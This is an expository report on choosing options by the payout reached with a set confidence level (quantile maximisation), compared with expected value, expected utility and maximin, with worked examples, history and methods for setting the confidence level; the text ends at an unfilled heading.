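# Choosing by the payout reached with a given confidence: a risk-averse rule compared with expected value and maximin

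## The rule and the two it is compared with

An agent choosing under risk knows the possible results of each option and how probable each result is, but not which one will come about. One way to choose is to fix a probability, say 90%, and find the highest payout that each option has at least that probability of reaching. The agent then takes the option for which this payout is highest. The fixed probability is called the confidence level, α, and a higher α makes the agent more cautious.

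When payoffs are symmetric, this confidence rule runs between two older rules as α changes. One is expected value, the probability-weighted average of an option's payoffs. The other is maximin, under which the agent looks only at the worst that could happen. When payoffs are not symmetric, the rule still matches maximin at one end but does not match expected value at the other, contrary to a common claim.

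### Payoff distributions

A payoff distribution lists every payoff that an option can yield, each with its probability. The probabilities add up to 1. An option that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and 20 otherwise is {100, 0.6; 20, 0.4} in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). X is the payoff itself, which the agent learns only afterwards. The probabilities may be objective chances, as with a fair coin, or the agent's own degrees of belief, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

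Four options will serve as an example throughout.

| Option | Payoff distribution |
|---|---|
| A | 40 for certain |
| B | 100 with probability 0.6; 20 with probability 0.4 |
| C | 1,000 with probability 0.1; 30 with probability 0.85; 0 with probability 0.05 |
| D | 5,000 with probability 0.001; 0 with probability 0.999 |

A resembles a fixed wage, D resembles a lottery ticket, and C resembles a speculative investment that usually returns a little and occasionally returns a lot.

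### Expected value and expected utility

To find an option's expected value, multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results:

E(X) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The expected value of C is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.85 × 30 + 0.05 × 0 = 125.5. The expected values of A, B and D are 40, 68 and 5, so an agent who maximises expected value chooses C. However, C has a 90% chance of paying 30 or less, which is worse than A, and 100 of its expected 125.5 comes from the 10% chance of 1,000.

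Large payoffs with small probabilities can dominate the expected value. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in a letter of 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, then ⅛ × 8), and the number of possible endings is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. An agent who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the gamble pays $4 or less three times in four.

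The usual repair is to average the worth of the money to the agent instead of the money. A utility function u assigns a number to each payoff, and the agent maximises expected utility:

EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected value is the special case of expected utility in which u(x) = x. If u is concave, so that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* includes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying it can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, although both face the same odds and prizes.

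The choice depends on how far the curve bends. With u(x) = √x, the expected utilities of A, B, C and D are about 6.32, 7.79, 7.82 and 0.07, so C stays narrowly ahead. With the cube root, which bends more, B beats C by 3.87 to 3.64. Both functions put the payoffs in the same order, yet they lead to different choices. Expected utility therefore needs cardinal utility, which compares the sizes of differences between outcomes. Ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, is not enough. Expected utility is nevertheless the prevailing theory of rational choice, and most writers on the confidence rule present their work as a departure from it.

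### Maximin and maximax

Maximin takes no account of how probable the payoffs are. The agent finds the worst payoff that each option can yield and takes the option whose worst payoff is best. In symbols, the agent maximises

min(X) = the smallest xᵢ with pᵢ > 0

The worst payoffs of the four options are 40, 20, 0 and 0, so an agent who follows maximin chooses A. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule for problems in which the agent has no probabilities, and it makes good sense there. Where probabilities are available, maximin can be very wasteful because it ignores them. C would still score 0 if its chance of paying nothing were one in a billion. Rostek (2010) remarks in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that people who followed maximin would not invest or drive.

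Under maximax, the opposite extreme, the agent takes the option with the highest possible payoff. That option is D, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of that payoff.

### The confidence rule

For any payout u, one can ask how likely an option is to pay at least u. This probability, P(X ≥ u), can only fall or stay level as u rises. The secured payout is the point at which the agent has to stop raising u:

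S_α(X) = the largest u for which P(X ≥ u) ≥ α

The confidence rule is to choose the option with the highest S_α.

At α = 0.9, the secured payout of C is 30, because C pays 30 or more with probability 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95 but pays 1,000 with probability only 0.1. B reaches 100 with probability only 0.6, and its secured payout is 20. The secured payouts of A and D are 40 and 0, so the agent chooses A.

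If the confidence level drops to 0.5, a probability of 0.6 is enough, so the secured payout of B rises from 20 to 100. The secured payouts of the other three options do not change, and the agent chooses B.

| Option | Expected value | Worst payoff | Best payoff | S_α at α = 0.9 | S_α at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 68 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 125.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
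| D | 5 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | C | A | D | A | B |

Unlike an expected value, the secured payout in these examples is always an amount the option can pay. It is also finite when the expected value is infinite. For example, the St Petersburg gamble secures $2 at α = 0.9 and $4 at α = 0.5.

A secured payout is not guaranteed. An agent who takes C still receives less than 30 one time in twenty, and the size of the shortfall does not affect S_α at α = 0.9. If C cost the agent 10,000 in its bad 5% of cases instead of paying nothing, its expected value would drop to −374.5, but its secured payout would still be 30. Similarly, if the prize in D rose from 5,000 to 5 million, D would have the highest expected value of the four, at 5,000, but its secured payout would remain 0. Rostek counts this insensitivity to large gains in the rule's favour, since it keeps rare and extreme payoffs from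 driving the choice. The rule's insensitivity to large losses is harder to accept.

The secured payout S_α is a quantile. The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value below which a share τ of the distribution lies, and S_α is the (1 − α)-quantile, up to a convention about ties. At α = 0.5, it is the median. Economists usually state the rule in terms of τ, so a low number in their papers means caution. Some write α for τ, so their α of 0.1 is a confidence level of 0.9 in this report.

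### Where the rule came from

The rule has more than one origin. The oldest line of work began in the 1950s, when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were planning the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, and sales of the oil depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the first model was a game against nature with a minimax solution, which is maximin stated for losses. This solution protects the company against an opponent who knows its plans and wishes it harm, and such "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather.

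The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand could exceed what it was able to supply, as had happened several times, so no plan could work in every case. The three researchers therefore replaced the absolute requirement with a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with at least a set probability. They published the method, chance-constrained programming, in 1958.

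A chance constraint limits what an agent may do but doesn't specify what the agent should maximise. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) considered three goals: the highest expected value, the lowest variance (how widely results spread around their average) and the highest probability of success. If success means exceeding a fixed payoff, the third goal is the target-probability rule. The closely related confidence rule fixes the probability and maximises the payoff. Under the target-probability rule, an agent who wants more than 50 from the four options above would choose B, which has a 0.6 probability of delivering it.

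In work on investment, Kataoka made the payout reached with a given probability a goal in its own right in 1963. His rule is the confidence rule itself. The investor fixes an acceptable probability of falling short, such as 0.1, and looks for the portfolio with the highest return level that it will miss with at most that probability. The rule belongs to a family of "safety-first" rules that Ding and Lu compare in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*. Under Roy's rule of 1952, the investor minimizes the chance of a disastrous return. Under Telser's rule of 1955, the investor seeks the highest expected return among portfolios that keep this chance below a limit.

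Operations researchers soon took up the idea. Geoffrion (1967), in *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria*, compared maximising expected value, the target-probability rule and maximising a "fractile", another word for a quantile, in planning problems with normally distributed payoffs. Geoffrion's method also shows how much expected value the agent gives up for a better fractile, so the agent can see the trade-off before choosing a confidence level. Cassidy, Field and Kirby (1972), in *Solution of a Satisficing Model for Random Payoff Games*, applied the rule to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and chance decides the amounts. The player seeks the highest payoff level achievable "with a specified confidence". Charnes and colleagues state the same problem and require the confidence level to hold whatever strategy the opponent adopts.

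Decision theorists came to the rule later and for a different reason. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) looked for sensible models of choice under risk that could do without cardinal utility, and found two. One was the target-probability rule, which Manski called "utility mass" and which goes back at least to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. The other was "quantile utility", the confidence rule applied to utilities, which Manski wrote "appears not to have been proposed previously". It probably was new as a general theory of choice covering outcomes of any kind, but Kataoka had stated the rule for sums of money more than twenty years before. Manski's published version of 1988 cites neither Kataoka nor Geoffrion.

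Manski regarded expected utility, quantile utility and utility mass as each one possible form of rational behaviour, and did not think the two newer ones were superior or expect them to describe real people better. Little followed for two decades, until Rostek supplied axioms for the quantile rule. These are conditions on an agent's preferences that hold exactly when the agent is maximising some quantile. Maximin maximises the lowest quantile and maximax the highest.

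More recent papers have widened the rule's use. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, study quantile criteria for agents who must choose using sample data. They cite value-at-risk in finance as a sign that quantiles matter to decision makers. Value-at-risk is the secured payout stated as a loss. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is 1 million at 95% confidence, the bank will lose no more than 1 million that day with probability 0.95, so its secured payout at α = 0.95 is −1 million.

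*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) applies the same mathematics to public policy. The members of a population replace the possible outcomes, and a planner ranks policies by the welfare of the person at a chosen position from the bottom. If that position is the very bottom, the rule becomes the principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by its worst-off member. Medical researchers have long compared treatments by median survival time, which in effect applies the rule at α = 0.5.

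## How to compute the payout reached with a given probability

If an option has a finite list of possible payoffs, we can sort them from best to worst and add up their probabilities in that order. The secured payout is the first payoff at which the running total reaches α. This works because the running total at any payoff is the probability of receiving that payoff or a better one.

| Option | Payoff | Probability | Running total |
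|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 20 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 30 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

At α = 0.9, the total is high enough only at a payout of 20 for B and 30 for C, so their secured payouts are the same as before.

The same table gives the payout at every other confidence level. B secures 100 for any α up to 0.6 and 20 above that. C secures 1,000 up to 0.1, then 30 up to 0.95, then 0. Raising α can therefore reverse a choice more than once. An agent choosing between B and C would take C up to 0.1, B from 0.1 to 0.6, C again from 0.6 to 0.95, and B above 0.95.

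The agent can also work from the bottom of the list, discarding the worst payoffs as long as their combined probability is no more than 1 − α. The worst payoff left is the secured payout. For C at α = 0.9, the agent can discard the payoff of 0, which has probability 0.05, but not the 30 as well, so the secured payout is 30. If a simulation produces 1,000 equally likely results, the secured payout at α = 0.9 is the 900th best.

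### Ties

Suppose a fair coin pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and α is 0.5. The coin pays 100 or more with probability exactly 0.5, which is enough, so its secured payout is 100. In symbols, the secured payout is

S_α(X) = sup{u : P(X ≥ u) ≥ α}

where "sup" means the upper limit of the set. Manski and Rostek use a different definition, the lower quantile:

inf{z : P(X ≤ z) ≥ τ}, with τ = 1 − α

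Here "inf" means the lower limit. The coin pays 0 or less with probability 0.5, so its lower quantile is 0. An agent choosing between the coin and a sure 50 takes the coin under the first definition and the sure 50 under the second.

The secured payout is the payoff at which the running total reaches α, and the lower quantile is the payoff at which it exceeds α. The two differ only when the total equals α exactly at some payoff better than the worst. For B this happens at α = 0.6, and for C at 0.1 and 0.95. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives the general condition that the two definitions agree if and only if P(X ≤ x) = τ for at most one value of x. For the coin, this probability is 0.5 at every x from 0 up to just below 100. The definitions never differ for a continuous distribution with no gaps, but they often do in textbook examples with round probabilities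 and a round α.

Acerbi and Tasche point out that when the two quantiles differ, the estimate from a sample keeps moving between them, however large the sample grows. With the coin, the sample median depends on whether more flips landed heads or tails.

Published conventions vary, so a writer has to say which one applies. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) uses the upper quantile, which is the secured payout. *Expectile Quadrangle and Applications* (2023) treats the quantile as the whole interval between the lower and upper values, which for the coin is everything from 0 to 100. A compromise value inside the interval makes no sense if the outcomes are only ranked. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) gives an example with three ranked outcomes that have probabilities 0.5, 0.2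 and 0.3, from worst to best. The lower median is the worst outcome and the upper median is the middle one.

Changing from gains to losses also swaps the lower and upper quantiles. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of control methods, uses the lower quantile of a cost, which corresponds to the upper quantile of the payoff because a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed. A reader who reverses the sign but still uses the lower quantile will get a different answer whenever there is a tie.

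The lower quantile needs a special case at τ = 0, where every z satisfies the condition and the formula gives minus infinity. Rostek therefore defines the 0-quantile separately, with a formula that gives the worst payoff. The definition of S_α needs no exception because it already gives the worst payoff at α = 1.

### Normally distributed payoffs

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the secured payout has a formula. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. The agent needs the largest u that satisfies

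P(X ≥ u) = 1 − Φ((u − μ)/σ) ≥ α

Rearranging gives (u − μ)/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − α) = −Φ⁻¹(α). Writing z_α for Φ⁻¹(α), the result is

S_α = μ − z_α σ

For a normally distributed payoff, the payout reached with probability α is the mean minus a number of standard deviations that depends only on α. That number is 0 at α = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99. Below 0.5 it is negative, so a larger standard deviation raises the payout. Singh, Jouini and Lisser (2015) derive this formula in *Existence of Nash equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games* and extend it to other symmetric bell-shaped families, for which only the number of standard deviations changes.

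Suppose a wide option has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, and a narrow option has mean 8 and standard deviation 2. They secure the same amount, 7.5, when 10 − 10z = 8 − 2z, which gives z = 0.25 and α = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60. At any higher confidence level, the narrow option secures more, even though its mean is lower.

| α | z_α | Wide option (μ 10, σ 10) | Narrow option (μ 8, σ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
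| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | −2.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | −13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | −20.9 | 1.8 |

The secured payout falls as α approaches 1, and at α = 1 it is minus infinity, because a normal variable can take any value, however low. Every normally distributed option then scores the same, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. But the secured payout falls slowly, and at α = 0.999999 the narrow option still secures about −1.5. The problem does not arise if payoffs have a floor, as when an investor can lose no more than the sum invested.

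The formula also helps when an investor can mix assets in any proportions, because a mix of jointly normal returns is itself normal. The investor looks for the mix with the highest μ − z_α σ. Ding and Lu show that if investors can sell short (sell borrowed assets) without limit, a best mix exists only above a certain confidence level. Below that level, ever larger short positions add more to the mean than the formula subtracts for the added spread, so the secured payout rises without limit. With normal returns, the threshold in their example market is about 0.57.

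### Fixing the payoff instead of the probability

Under the target-probability rule, the agent fixes a payoff t and chooses the option whose payoff X has the highest P(X > t). A firm that will go bankrupt unless it earns a minimum return has an obvious reason to choose this way.

If the list of possible payoffs is finite, the agent adds up the probabilities of all payoffs above the target t, which is how B came out best for a target of 50. With a target of 10, A and B are both certain to pay more than the target, so the rule ranks them equally. Manski recounts that Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that the rule is a special case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 for any payoff above the target and 0 for any other.

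For normal payoffs, the probability of exceeding a target t is Φ((μ − t)/σ), so the agent maximises (μ − t)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the target. If the target is above the mean, this number is negative and a larger spread raises the probability of success. With a target of 5, the narrow option succeeds with probability 0.93 and the wide one with 0.69. With a target of 12, the probabilities are 0.02 for the narrow option and 0.42 for the wide one. *Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion* reports a related result for investing firms: if the target is no higher than the best expected return the firm can afford, its best choice is an efficient portfolio in Harry Markowitz's sense, one that no other portfolio beats on both mean and variance. This no longer holds for higher targets.

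An agent who can solve one problem can use it to solve the other, because an option secures at least u exactly when it reaches u with probability at least α:

S_α(X) ≥ u if and only if P(X ≥ u) ≥ α

Gilbert and colleagues use a binary search to find the highest payout that some option reaches with probability at least α. The search starts with a guessed payout and finds the option most likely to reach it. If that probability is at least α, the next guess is higher, and otherwise it is lower. Each round halves the remaining range.

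For the four options at α = 0.9, the search starts with the range from 0 to 5,000. The first guess, 2,500, fails because only D can reach it, with probability 0.001. The next five guesses also fail, down to 78, which B reaches with probability 0.6. The seventh guess, 39, succeeds because A reaches it for certain. After 13 rounds the range is less than 1 wide and contains 40, the secured payout of A. With four options this is slower than using the table, but it helps when there are too many plans to list, since each round is an ordinary expected-utility problem.

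Another method is to choose the plan and the payout together. Norkin, Kibzun and Naumov (2013), in *Reduction of Two-Stage Probabilistic Optimization Problems with Discrete Distribution of Random Data*, do this for planning problems with a finite number of scenarios. In terms of payoffs, the planner chooses a plan and a payout u to make u as large as possible, subject to the chance constraint that the plan pays at least u with probability α or more. Each scenario has a yes-or-no variable for whether the plan must pay at least u there, and the scenarios where it need not do so can have a combined probability of at most 1 − α.

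The hard part is deciding which scenarios to give up, and the rest is often a routine optimisation. With 20 equally likely scenarios and α = 0.9, the planner can give up two, so there are 190 pairs to try. With 200 scenarios, the planner can give up twenty, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose them. Norkin and colleagues therefore use standard software that rules out most combinations without trying them.

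Either problem can be used to solve the other, but an agent who sets t and α separately may get two different rankings. With t = 9, the wide option ranks higher because it reaches the target with probability 0.54, compared with 0.31 for the narrow option. With α = 0.9, the narrow option ranks higher because the payout it reaches with that probability is 5.4, compared with −2.8 for the wide option. The two rules agree on this pair only if t is below 7.5 and α is above 0.60, or t is above 7.5 and α is below 0.60.

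Ding and Lu find the same for portfolios. Roy's rule minimises the chance of missing a target return. If that target is below the expected return of the least risky portfolio, Roy's rule and Kataoka's confidence rule select the same portfolio at exactly one confidence level. That level is about 0.59 in their example, which uses normally distributed returns.

### The best of several draws

Manski uses a search problem to show where quantiles are easier to work with than expected values. An agent can collect offers, such as job offers or price quotes, at a cost of c each. The agent chooses the number of offers, n, in advance and keeps the best one. The offers are independent draws from a known continuous distribution H, where H(w) is the probability that an offer is at most w. An agent who collects no offers gets 0.

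The agent's net payoff is the best offer minus cn. It is at most t only if all n offers are at most t + cn, which has probability H(t + cn)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for t gives the secured payout:

S_α = H⁻¹((1 − α)^(1/n)) − cn

The agent computes this payout for each n and picks the n with the highest result, or collects no offers if every result is negative. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and each costs 6, the formula is 100(1 − α)^(1/n) − 6n.

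| Offers collected (n) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | −5.9 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 19.6 | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 28.4 | 3.5 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 32.2 | 7.6 | −6.2 |
| 5 | 57.1 | 33.1 | 9.8 | −4.9 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 10.4 | −4.4 |
| 7 | 48.6 | 30.0 | 9.8 | −4.7 |
| Best choice | 3 offers | 5 offers | 6 offers | none |

As α rises, the agent becomes more cautious and at first collects more offers, because each extra offer makes a poor result less likely. At α = 0.999, the payout it can secure doesn't cover the cost of searching, however many offers it collects, so it doesn't search.

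The target-probability rule is as easy to apply. The probability of a net payoff above t is 1 − H(t + cn)ⁿ. With a target of 50, the best choice is four offers, which gives a 0.70 probability of exceeding the target.

To maximise expected value, the agent needs the average of the best of n offers. For most distributions, this is an integral that must be computed separately for each n. If offers are evenly spread, however, the average is 100n/(n + 1), and an agent maximising expected value would collect three.

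Expected values are easier to work with than secured payouts when one gamble leads to another, because they can be averaged. If a fair coin decides whether the agent receives A or B, the expected value of the combined gamble is the average of 40 and 68, which is 54. At α = 0.5, A secures 40 and B secures 100, which average 70, but the combined gamble secures only 40 because it pays 100 with probability 0.3, 40 with probability 0.5 and 20 with probability 0.2.

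## Choosing the confidence level

An agent who uses the confidence rule has to pick α, and a higher α is supposed to be more cautious. To make that precise, we need a way to tell which of two options is riskier. Manski defines "riskier" using only the probability of reaching each payout, without an average or a utility curve.

### When one option is riskier than another

Under this definition, option Y is riskier than option X if there is some payout s for which

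P(X ≥ u) ≥ P(Y ≥ u) for every u up to s

P(X ≥ u) ≤ P(Y ≥ u) for every u above s

The safer option, X, is at least as likely as the riskier option, Y, to reach any low payout, and Y is at least as likely as X to reach any high one. Economists call this single crossing. If you plot the probability of a payout of at most t against t for each option, X's curve starts below Y's and crosses it once.

Of the four example options, A is the safest, because a sure payoff is safer than any gamble. D is the riskiest, because it is the least likely to reach any payout up to 1,000 and the only one that can pay more. Neither B nor C is safer than the other, because B is more likely to reach payouts up to 20 and from 30 to 100, while C is more likely to reach payouts from 20 to 30 and above 100.

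Expected utility theory usually uses a narrower definition of "riskier", which Manski takes from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. This definition applies only to options with the same mean, and one option is riskier than another if it is the other plus noise that averages zero. The four options all have different means, so this definition cannot rank any of them.

Manski defines a version of "adding noise" without referring to the mean. For example, let X pay 40 or 60 with equal probability, and let s be 50. A second, independent draw gives 0 or 300 with equal probability. If X is 50 or below, the new payoff is the lower of the two numbers; otherwise it is the higher. The result pays 0, 40, 60 or 300, each with probability 0.25. Some low payoffs are now lower and some high payoffs are higher, but the chance of more than 50 is still one half. The mean has doubled from 50 to 100.

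Manski calls this a minmax spread and proves that it always yields a riskier option in the single-crossing sense. Conversely, if Y is riskier than X and the two are equally likely to exceed s, some minmax spread turns X into Y, although the second draw may have to depend on the first.

### Why a higher α is more cautious

By Manski's Proposition 3, if an agent strictly prefers the safer of two comparable options, then every agent with a higher confidence level α likes the safer option at least as much as the riskier one.

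To prove this, suppose the first agent strictly prefers the safer option X. Then Y's secured payout is at most s. If it were above s, Y would secure at least as much as X, because Y is at least as likely as X to reach any payout above s. Raising α can only lower Y's secured payout or leave it unchanged, so that payout is still at most s. X is at least as likely as Y to reach any payout up to s, so X reaches Y's secured payout with probability at least the new α and therefore secures at least as much as Y.

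The wide and narrow normal options from the last section fit this pattern. Their curves cross once, and the choice between them switches once, at α ≈ 0.60. The proposition gives no such order for B and C, which is why an agent who keeps raising α switches between them three times.

The proposition allows ties. Agents with α of 0.7 and 0.99 both prefer A to B, so that choice cannot tell them apart.

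Rostek interprets the result in terms of downside risk, the chance of ending up below some level. Of two options with a single crossing, the riskier one has more downside risk, and an agent with a higher α is more averse to it. The scale runs from maximin at α = 1, the most averse, to maximax at α = 0, the most tolerant. Every agent has a place on this scale, so any two can be ranked.

Because the rule ignores the size of rare losses, an agent who sets a high confidence level can still choose the riskier option. Suppose one option pays 50 but has a 5% chance of losing 10,000, and another pays 50 but has a 20% chance of losing 10. The first is riskier by Manski's definition. At α = 0.9, the first option secures 50 and the second secures −10, so the agent chooses the first. The agent switches to the second only when α is above 0.95.

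### One number in place of a curve

Under expected utility, an agent's attitude to risk comes from the utility curve and can change with wealth, as with Bernoulli's rich man and pauper. Suppose an agent whose utility is the square root of total wealth must choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. With no other money, the agent gets a utility of √40 ≈ 6.32 from the sure sum and an average of 5 from the gamble, so the agent takes the sure sum. If the agent already has 100, the sure sum gives √140 ≈ 11.83 and the gamble averages 12.07, so the agent gambles.

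Prior wealth doesn't affect the choice under the confidence rule. Adding 100 to every outcome adds 100 to every secured payout, so the order of the options stays the same. An agent with α above 0.5 takes the sure 40 and any other agent gambles, however wealthy they are. Multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand also preserves the order, as does applying any increasing utility function, so the shape of that function doesn't affect the choice either.

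Rostek presents this as a strength, since one number describes the agent for small and large gambles and at every level of wealth. Two expected-utility agents may have no fixed order of caution, because one's utility curve may bend more at low sums and the other's at high sums, so that each is more cautious in some choices. Manski adds that α can be used to compare people who want different things. If one person prefers the seaside and another the mountains, the one with the higher α is still more cautious, because risk is defined in terms of how good each result is for the person concerned.

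The same property can be a weakness. Many people would accept a 30% chance of losing 10 but not a 30% chance of losing their home. An expected-utility agent can have a single utility curve that fits both attitudes. An agent who follows the confidence rule has to use a higher α when their home is at stake, and the rule includes no method for deciding when to raise α or by how much.

The two theories also make different predictions about insurance. Rostek models a drug plan whose price equals the expected claims. Every expected-utility agent with a concave utility curve buys full cover. Under the confidence rule, agents with a higher α buy more cover, but only the agent with α = 1 insures fully, and some buy none.

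The difference shows up again in the price an agent puts on risk. Manski defines the risk premium as the amount that one must take off a certain sum c to leave the agent indifferent between that sum and a gamble. Under the confidence rule, the gamble is worth exactly its secured payout, so

risk premium = c − S_α(X)

At α = 0.9, B secures 20, so its premium relative to option A's sure 40 is 20. At α = 0.5 the premium is −60, so A's sure sum would have to rise by 60 to match B. Textbooks often measure the premium from the gamble's expected value instead, but the sure sum the agent would accept is the same.

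An agent with square-root utility and no other wealth would value B at a sure 60.7. This value falls smoothly towards 20 as the utility curve bends more sharply. Under the confidence rule, B can only be worth 100 or 20.

An expected-utility agent with a straight-line utility function is risk-neutral, so it values each gamble at its expected value. An agent with α = 0.5 values each gamble at its median. Manski sees "no compelling theoretical reason" to call this agent risk-neutral too, though he allows that doing so may be convenient in some applications. The median can lie far from the mean when payoffs are lopsided, and no other α matches the mean for every gamble. Manski and Mullahy likewise give the median no special status when they rank public policies. Calling someone with α = 0.6 "risk-averse" therefore relies on a convention, although calling them more risk-averse than someone with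 α = 0.4 does not.

### Ways to set α

One way to set α is to compare the cost of overestimating with the cost of underestimating. Suppose a farmer has to promise a quantity of grain before the harvest. Each tonne promised but not delivered costs 9 in penalties, and each tonne harvested but not promised loses 1 because the farmer has to sell it cheaply. Overestimating the harvest by a tonne is therefore nine times as costly as underestimating it by a tonne.

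Promising one more tonne costs the farmer 9 if the harvest falls short and saves 1 if it does not. The extra tonne is worth promising as long as the harvest is more than nine times as likely to cover it as to fall short. The farmer should therefore stop at the quantity that the harvest reaches with probability 0.9, which is the secured payout at α = 0.9. If the harvest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, that quantity is 10 tonnes.

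| Promise (tonnes) | Expected cost of promising too much | Expected cost of promising too little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| 20 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 50 | 112.5 | 12.5 | 125 |

The general result, which Manski uses to explain what a quantile maximiser is doing, is that S_α is the forecast with the lowest expected cost when over-prediction and under-prediction have weights in the ratio α to 1 − α. (Manski's own α is the quantile τ, so the ratio in the paper is the other way round.) To find the confidence level, divide the cost of an overestimate by the sum of the two costs:

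α = cost of over-prediction / (cost of over-prediction + cost of under-prediction)

If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, α is 0.5. If overestimates are 3 times as bad, α is 0.75, and if they are 99 times as bad, it is 0.99. If underestimates are worse, α is below 0.5.

This method assumes that an error of 20 tonnes costs twice as much as an error of 10. If costs instead grow with the square of the error, the best forecast is the expected value when both kinds of error have equal weight, and a quantity called an expectile when they don't.

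The method gives the single figure to forecast for each option, but it does not justify choosing the option with the highest forecast. The farmer's expected cost at the best promise is 45, but another crop with a slightly lower secured harvest might have a much lower expected cost. The cost ratio is a better guide when the agent will commit to a figure, such as a budget or a delivery promise, and cares most about how large that figure can be.

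An agent with no such costs in mind can find α by asking how likely a prize of 100, with nothing otherwise, would have to be before they gave up a sure 40 for it. Under the confidence rule the answer is α, because the gamble secures 100 if its chance of paying is at least α, and 0 if it is lower. The answer should be the same if the sure sum is 10 or 90. Someone who maximises expected value would instead answer 0.1 for the sure 10, 0.4 for the sure 40 and 0.9 for the sure 90. If a person's answers change with the sure sum in this way, no single α describes their choices.

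A third approach starts from the disasters that the agent does not want to overlook. An outcome with probability p at the bottom of the distribution can affect the secured payout only if α is above 1 − p. For a 5% chance of ruin to count, α must therefore be above 0.95, and for a 1% chance it must be above 0.99. The cost ratio may give a level below this minimum, in which case the agent may need a separate limit on the chance of ruin.

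Some industries have standard levels. *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) mentions that oil and gas executives look at the amounts a well will exceed with probability 90%, 50% and 10%, known as P90, P50 and P10. Banks that use value-at-risk typically look at the worst 1% or 5% of results, so α is 0.99 or 0.95.

### When a small change in α changes the choice

The four example options lead to these choices:

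| Confidence level | Choice | Secured payout |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | D | 5,000 |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.1 | C | 1,000 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | B | 100 |
| Above 0.6 | A | 40 |

An agent who cannot decide between 0.7 and 0.95 can use either, because both lead to A, but moving from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the choice. At 0.60 option B secures 100, and at 0.61 it secures only 20, so the agent switches from B to A and gives up 28 in expected value. Hardly anyone can say that 0.61 describes their caution and 0.60 does not, so it is sensible to work out the choice for a range of α around the chosen level and see whether it holds.

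Jumps are not limited to options with a few possible payoffs. In *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) study an investor who can divide money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the investor puts a share w in the risky asset, whose return is R, and the rest in the safe asset, whose return is r, the secured return is

S_α(wR + (1 − w)r) = w S_α(R) + (1 − w)r

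This is a straight line in w, so the best share is 1 if the risky asset secures more than r and 0 if it secures less. With a safe return of 2% and a normally distributed risky return with mean 6% and standard deviation 15%, the best share switches from 1 to 0 at α ≈ 0.605. An investor with α = 0.60 puts everything in the risky asset, and one with α = 0.61 puts everything in the safe one. By contrast, an investor who maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance moves money gradually into the safe asset as caution increases.

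De Castro and colleagues also apply the rule to monthly US returns from 1980 to 2016 on Treasury bills, a bond index and the S&P 500 share index. The investor holds only Treasury bills at high confidence levels, only shares at low levels, and varying mixtures of the three assets in between. So with more than one risky asset, the move from bills to shares need not happen in a single jump.

### Whether people choose this way

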